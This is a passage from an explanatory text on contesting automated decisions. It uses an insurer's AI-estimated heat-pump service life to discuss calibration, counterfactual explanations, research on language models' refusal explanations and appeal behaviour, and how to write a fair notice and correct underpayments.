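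The model is overconfident, mostly when its stated confidence is close to 100%. If it gave the 15 years with 95% confidence, the insurer should treat that as about 80%, or lower if the results for heating appliances are worse. The insurer could then send all answers below some corrected confidence to a person.

Good calibration doesn't make a model knowledgeable. A model that was right half the time and always gave 50% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but its answers would be poor evidence of how long heat pumps last. Calibration is also a property of many answers taken together. A corrected confidence of 80% describes appliances in general, so the owner's evidence about her own pump could easily outweigh it, even though 80% arguably meets the ordinary civil standard that a fact be more likely than not.

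### Agreement across runs

The insurer might point out that the model gave 15 years in 17 of 20 runs without any passages. Repetition would be impressive from independent witnesses. If three witnesses were each right 70% of the time and erred independently, the chance that at least two of them were right would be

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

or about 78%. Adding more witnesses would raise it further.

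Runs of one model are not independent in this way, because they all use the same weights. If the model learned the 15-year figure from pages about gas boilers, it could repeat the mistake in all 20 runs. Asking models from different companies helps somewhat, but they may have learned from many of the same web pages and share errors.

Disagreement between runs is more informative than agreement. If the model answers 12, 15, 18 and 20 years about equally often, the insurer has good reason not to rely on any of them. Agreement across runs is therefore a reasonable minimum requirement, but it should give the figure little extra weight.

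### How often current models are wrong without search

Error rates depend so heavily on the questions that a single figure for "language models" would mean little. The experiment on knowledge conflicts described earlier gives some idea of the rate for models from 2026. Of the 142 exam questions that suited Luo and colleagues' purpose, all five models reliably answered only 86 without a document. At least one model did not reliably answer each of the other 56 (39%).

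This shows that a capable model can be unreliable on a question whose answer is in a textbook. It is not an error rate for any single model, since one weak model would be enough to exclude a question. Exam questions also have a definite correct answer, whereas the normal life of a heat pump depends on the type, the climate and what "normal" means. An insurer should therefore rely on its own test, and repeat that test whenever it changes the model.

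### When to rely on an unsourced figure

For now, the best rule is to treat a fact from a model's weights as a lead. Anyone who wants to rely on it should first look for an independent source, then show the figure and the source to the person affected and let them respond. In the Dutch case, the judge could have used ChatGPT to work out that he needed a lifespan and an electricity price, looked up both, and invited the parties to respond. If he found no source, he could have told them what figure he was considering and asked for evidence. The insurer can do the same with the 15-year figure, after the kind of neutral search described earlier.

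There is a serious case for allowing more. An engineer's report could cost more than the €750 in dispute, and requiring proof of every background fact would make small claims slow and expensive, including for owners. Courts let experts rely on undocumented experience, and agencies may take official notice of facts that are open to dispute. A model tested for accuracy on hundreds of similar questions may be more reliable than a claims handler who has never been tested. Even the cautious draft of Rule 707 allows proof without an expert in exceptional circumstances.

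These are good arguments for letting the insurer use a model's figure as a starting point in small claims, if it has tested the model on similar items, tells the owner that the figure has no source, and replaces it if she produces a better one. They don't justify treating the figure as established because she hasn't disproved it. The insurer chose the model and can run it as often as it likes, while the owner may have only an old manual and a warranty card. If the manual gives a service life of 20 years for her pump and the insurer has only the model's figure of 15, the insurer should pay her €2,250.

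## Writing the notice and deciding the challenge

The owner of the heat pump has a manual that gives her model a service life of 20 years. She will send it to the insurer only if she knows that the service life determined her payment. She would not guess that from a letter that describes the pump as old and poorly maintained.

### What would have changed the result

In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed a kind of explanation that could help her. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to come out otherwise, for example that a bank would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned €5,000 more. If x is the person's data and D(x) is the decision, the explanation gives the x′ that

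minimises distance(x, x′), subject to D(x′) ≠ D(x)

A counterfactual explanation describes the most similar case that the system would have decided differently. A program finds this case by changing the data and rerunning the system until the decision flips. The program needs only inputs and outputs, so a bank can explain a decision without examining the model's internals. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) adds that such explanations take little computation and that laypeople readily understand them.

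The owner would have received €2,250 instead of €1,500 if the pump had been seven and a half years old, if it had cost €6,750, or if the system had assumed a service life of 20 years. All three statements are true, but only the last concerns a figure the insurer may have got wrong. A program that looked for the smallest percentage change would give her the statement about the age, which changes by 25%, compared with 33% for the service life and 50% for the price.

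Most programs would not test the effect of the service life, because they vary the data in the file and this file contains no service life. The insurer has to write different service lives into the file, as in the earlier tests, before it can tell her what difference they make.

### Enough to start a review

Huang and Grote distinguish recourse, which helps a person get a better decision next time, from contestability, which gives them grounds to demand that the organisation revoke a past decision. They set two standards for those grounds. Information meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error and so warrants a review, and the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. They call a decision contestable if the person has information that meets the triggering standard.

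They test counterfactuals against several kinds of error. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, failed to get low-skill service jobs after taking personality tests. It would help him to know that a better test score would have got him an interview, but he would still have to show that his illness lowered the score and had little bearing on the work. In an invented case, a model predicts that a vegan patient will suffer chronic fatigue. The patient has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron, so the usual link between a vegan diet and iron deficiency does not apply to him. A counterfactual about his diet would expose the mistake only to someone who knew all this. In another invented case, a bank refuses a mortgage because it has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual about that ratio would reveal the error, but showing the applicant her record would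 be simpler.

The right counterfactual would help in each case, but the organisation chooses which one to give. It could truthfully tell Behm that he would have got the job with a PhD. Giving him every relevant counterfactual is hardly practical, because discrimination may depend on a combination of characteristics, and ten protected characteristics produce 1,023 combinations.

Huang and Grote therefore want people to be able to put a limited number of their own questions to the system, helped by a case worker who knows the field and earlier disputes. The limit protects privacy, since someone with unlimited questions might reconstruct the model or infer other people's data. They concede that this costs money and may require organisations to be more open than they are now. Some critics would rather have independent institutions check that models are safe, but Huang and Grote reply that this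 takes away people's ability to act for themselves. For the heat pump, the cost would be small, because a web page with boxes for the price, age and service life would let the owner try as many values as she liked.

### Enough to reverse the decision

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* applies a stricter test, asking what would show that a decision was actually wrong. It distinguishes four findings, from strongest to weakest:

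- The decision was wrong about the person, for example because she would have repaid the loan.
- The decision was not what the data about her warranted.
- The system decides some similar case wrongly.
- The system's probability estimate is wrong for some similar case.

The paper argues that standard explanations can establish only the last two. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns €40,000 and would have approved it at €40,100. If people this similar should receive the same decision, at least one of the two decisions is wrong, but the mistake may be the approval and not the refusal. The assumption can also fail, since a bank may properly treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently. The paper proves similar limits for two other common methods, LIME, which estimates whether each feature makes the result more or less likely near a given case, and Anchors, which looks for conditions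 under which the decision stays the same.

It identifies three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal: errors in the person's data, relevant facts that the system never considered, and disagreement among equally good models. For disagreement, it proves that

chance that the decision is wrong ≥ the smaller of the share of models that approve and the share that refuse

If seven of ten models refuse a loan and three approve it, either seven or three of them are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. This assumes that the data are correct and that the bank has no reason to prefer one model. A 30% chance of error seems a better reason to start a review than to reverse a decision.

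The best defence of counterfactuals is that they can help someone find proof of an error without proving it themselves. "With 20 years you would have received €2,250" does not show that 15 years is wrong, but it shows the owner that her manual matters, and the manual can supply the proof. In discrimination cases, which the paper sets aside, a counterfactual may be nearly enough evidence by itself, for example if it shows that an applicant would have got an interview if he had been white.

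### True reasons that lead to another refusal

Some people want to know what to change before they apply again. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, November 2026) tested whether language models' explanations help them. In one case, a family applied for public housing in the United States with assets over $100,000 and a suitable home of its own, either of which alone made it ineligible. The model Gemma-4-12B explained only that the assets were too high. This was true, but if the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

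In the study, ordinary software made the decisions by applying written rules, so the correct reasons were always known. The language models only explained the refusals. Arunkumar rebuilt seven sets of rules: three for American food assistance, public housing and student aid, and four for access to computer systems. Twenty models wrote 141,750 explanations of refusals under these rules.

An explanation passed the main test if some change to the facts it cited could reverse the decision without the person asking for something else. Each independent reason for a refusal is a set of facts R. If C is the set of changeable facts that the explanation cites, it passes exactly when

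C shares at least one fact with every R

In the housing case, the reasons are {assets} and {home}, and the explanation cites only {assets}, so it fails.

Arunkumar looked at refusals that had several reasons and found 17,859 explanations that fully stated at least one true reason. Of these, 37% failed the test. The smaller open models passed in 23% to 70% of such refusals, while the five commercial models, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, passed in 92% to 99%. The commercial models' average fell to 84% when there were four or more independent reasons. Telling the models to name every rule helped all 14 open models that had passed less than 90% of the time.

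An explanation can pass this test without saying which change would work, so Arunkumar asked three of the smaller models to tell people exactly what to change, and had the software apply their advice as written. Between 81% and 86% of the explanations proposed a usable change, but only 17% to 21% led to an approval. When 13 models explained the refusal to the person in their own way, the advice worked in 8% to 56% of cases.

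The study is also relevant to organisations that use one model to check another's letters. When asked whether the reasons were correct, three models rated 84% to 89% of the explanations highly and could barely tell useful ones from useless ones. GPT-6 Luna could tell them apart almost perfectly when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

Arunkumar sampled invented combinations of facts, so 37% is not the share of real benefit claimants who receive useless advice. A language model identified the facts that each explanation cited. Checking 200 explanations by hand gave the same verdict in 95% of cases, but nobody checked by hand how the model extracted the proposed changes.

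The same thing could happen to the owner. Suppose the policy also capped payments for poorly maintained appliances at a third of the price. The cap alone would limit her to €1,500, so if the letter mentioned only the service life, she would look for a manual that could not help her. Arunkumar recommends generating explanations from the rules. The insurer could do this if its software recorded every deduction and limit it applied. The official commentary on Regulation B, the American credit rule, says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant. A lender that follows this advice should at least tell the applicant if further reasons apply.

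### Whether explanations help people contest

*People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a study from UCD Smurfit School in Dublin, suggests that explanations make people less inclined to appeal. In the study, 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received no explanation, another learned how the AI worked, and a third learned how it had reached its recommendation.

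| Measure, on a seven-point scale | No explanation | How the AI works | How it reached this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 | 4.33 |

Confidence in the reliability of the process rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one.

The press release describes no comparison between correct and mistaken rulings. According to the release, the groups differed only in the explanation, so the results cannot show whether the appeals people gave up were hopeless or good.

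If the appeals were hopeless, the explanations saved people time and money. One American participant in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) said an explanation might show you there was no reason to appeal, while another said you need the explanation to appeal. But explanations may also discourage people who would have won. In the Dublin study, feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. A courteous explanation of a wrong decision might produce the same feeling, and the owner of the heat pump might then not use her manual to challenge the decision.

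An experiment could settle this by including some rulings with errors that the explanation reveals. A good explanation should make people less inclined to appeal correct rulings and more inclined to appeal mistaken ones. An insurer can look for the same pattern in its own records. Suppose a new letter cuts challenges from 200 to 100. If successful challenges fall only from 60 to 55, the letter has mostly discouraged weak ones, but if they fall to 30, it is probably costing people money. The insurer should also review a random sample of decisions that nobody challenged.

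Other research has the same gap. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, found in two experiments that people consider human judges fairer than AI judges, and that a hearing and more understandable decisions narrow the difference. The experiments measured how fair people thought the process was, not whether it corrected mistakes. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of research on the UK, found no study of the effects on people whose legal matters were handled with AI.

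The evidence that explanations help readers catch errors is weak. In an experiment in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), people made predictions with the help of an AI system. Explanations neither helped them judge when to trust it nor made their predictions more accurate. That study predates current language models, but Arunkumar cites later work by Si and colleagues (2024) in which readers relied too heavily on wrong explanations, and by Gosciak and colleagues (2026) in which caseworkers followed a chatbot's answers about food assistance. Citations might help more, because the owner could discover that the 15-year figure isn't in the policy, but only if she opened it.

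People who might have to contest a decision want more than information. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes and asked them to imagine that a system planned by Amsterdam had flagged them for illegal holiday rentals. The participants wanted to discuss the information with officials and outside advisers, get support from the city and from others in the same position, and know who was responsible. Twenty-one interviews cannot show how common these wishes are, but the wishes fit Huang and Grote's argument for case workers. A notice should at least name someone the owner can call.

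### A bad notice and a good one

The insurer might send the owner this letter:

> We have assessed your claim for a heat pump. The pump was ten years old and poorly maintained, and may have had little value left. In line with your policy and invoice, we are paying you €1,500. If you have questions, please visit our help pages.

The letter is short and polite, and it refers to two real documents. But it gives poor maintenance as a reason, when the insurer's tests found no sign that maintenance mattered. It leaves out the calculation, the service life, the role of the automated system and how she can challenge the amount. The word "may" also leaves her unsure what the insurer is claiming.

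A better letter would cover the earlier disclosure checklist in terms that she can use:

> We are paying you €1,500 for your heat pump. An automated system set this amount, and no employee reviewed it. The calculation was €4,500 × (1 − 10 ÷ 15) = €1,500. The price and the age of ten years come from your invoice. Under your policy, we deduct for age over the pump's "normal service life", but the policy gives no number of years. **The system assumed 15 years, and we have no source for that figure.** With a service life of 18 years, you would receive €2,000, and with 20 years, €2,250. When we ran your claim 20 times, the system assumed 15 years in 13 runs, 20 years in six and 12 years in one. Our file also contains an assessor's note about poor maintenance, which we enclose. We found no sign that it affected the amount. If you think your pump would normally last longer than 15 years, you can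 call or write to Eva Brandt at the number and address below. A manual or a statement from an installer would help, but you can also ask her to look into it. She can change the amount, but asking for a review will not lower it. She will reply within one month. If you disagree with her decision, you can complain to the ombudsman or go to court.

Few insurers would want to admit that the payment varied between runs, so an insurer that had to disclose this would probably look up the service life before paying. It could test each type of appliance whenever it changed the AI model, rather than run every claim 20 times, and replace any figure that varied or had no source.

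### Deciding the owner's challenge

The owner sends Brandt the page of her manual that gives a service life of 20 years. Brandt first suspends deletion of the claim's record and opens the review. These steps should require little evidence, because the insurer has already admitted that its own figure has no source. A phone call asking where the 15 years came from would have been enough.

Brandt needs better evidence to change the payment. She checks that the manual covers the owner's model and that 20 years is its normal life rather than its maximum. If the manual assumes annual servicing, the assessor's note could matter to the second decision, although it had no visible effect on the first, and Brandt would have to let the owner respond to it before relying on it. But the policy refers to the item's normal service life and contains no deduction for neglect, so Brandt concludes that the note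 does not reduce the payment.

The only evidence for 15 years is the model's own output, so she accepts the manual's figure. She calculates the new payment herself:

4,500 × (1 − 10 ÷ 20) = €2,250

The insurer pays the owner another €750. Brandt's reply gives the new service life and its source, and the record shows who changed the figure and why.

She should not hand the decision back to the model. The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026) reports on an experiment with real appeal cases, which found that the quality of the legal arguments significantly influenced leading AI models. If the model decided, an owner with a lawyer might win where an owner with the same manual but no lawyer would lose. Good arguments sway people too, but Brandt can call an owner who writes badly and ask for the missing page.

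If the manual had turned out to cover a different pump, Brandt would still have had to look for a reliable service-life figure and show the owner what she found.

### Correcting the other claims

Other customers may have received too little for the same reason. If the system recorded the service life as a separate value, the insurer can search for every heat pump it valued using 15 years. If 20 years is correct for a pump that was no more than 15 years old, the shortfall is

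price × age × (1 ÷ 15 − 1 ÷ 20) = price × age ÷ 60

For the owner, this gives 4,500 × 10 ÷ 60 = €750. Three other invented claims for the same model show how much the shortfall can vary:

| Price | Age | Paid using 15 years | Due using 20 years | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €6,000 | 5 years | €4,000 | €4,500 | €500 |
| €3,600 | 12 years | €720 | €1,440 | €720 |
| €5,000 | 16 years | €0 | €1,000 | €1,000 |

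The customer with the oldest pump lost the most. A letter stating only that the pump had no value left would have given that customer little reason to complain, so the insurer should correct these payments without waiting for challenges.

The insurer has to check every heat-pump claim in which the service life had no source. If it searched only for claims that assumed 15 years, it would miss some underpaid customers, because the system sometimes assumed 12 years, which produces even lower payments. The insurer also can't apply one manual to every model, so it needs documented figures for the other types, and some of those may be lower than 20 years. If that means it overpaid some customers, it would be fairer to let them keep the money, since the mistake was the insurer's.

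Finally, once the insurer has tested and approved the change, it should put the documented service lives into a table that the system must use. Otherwise the next owner of the same pump could also receive €1,500.
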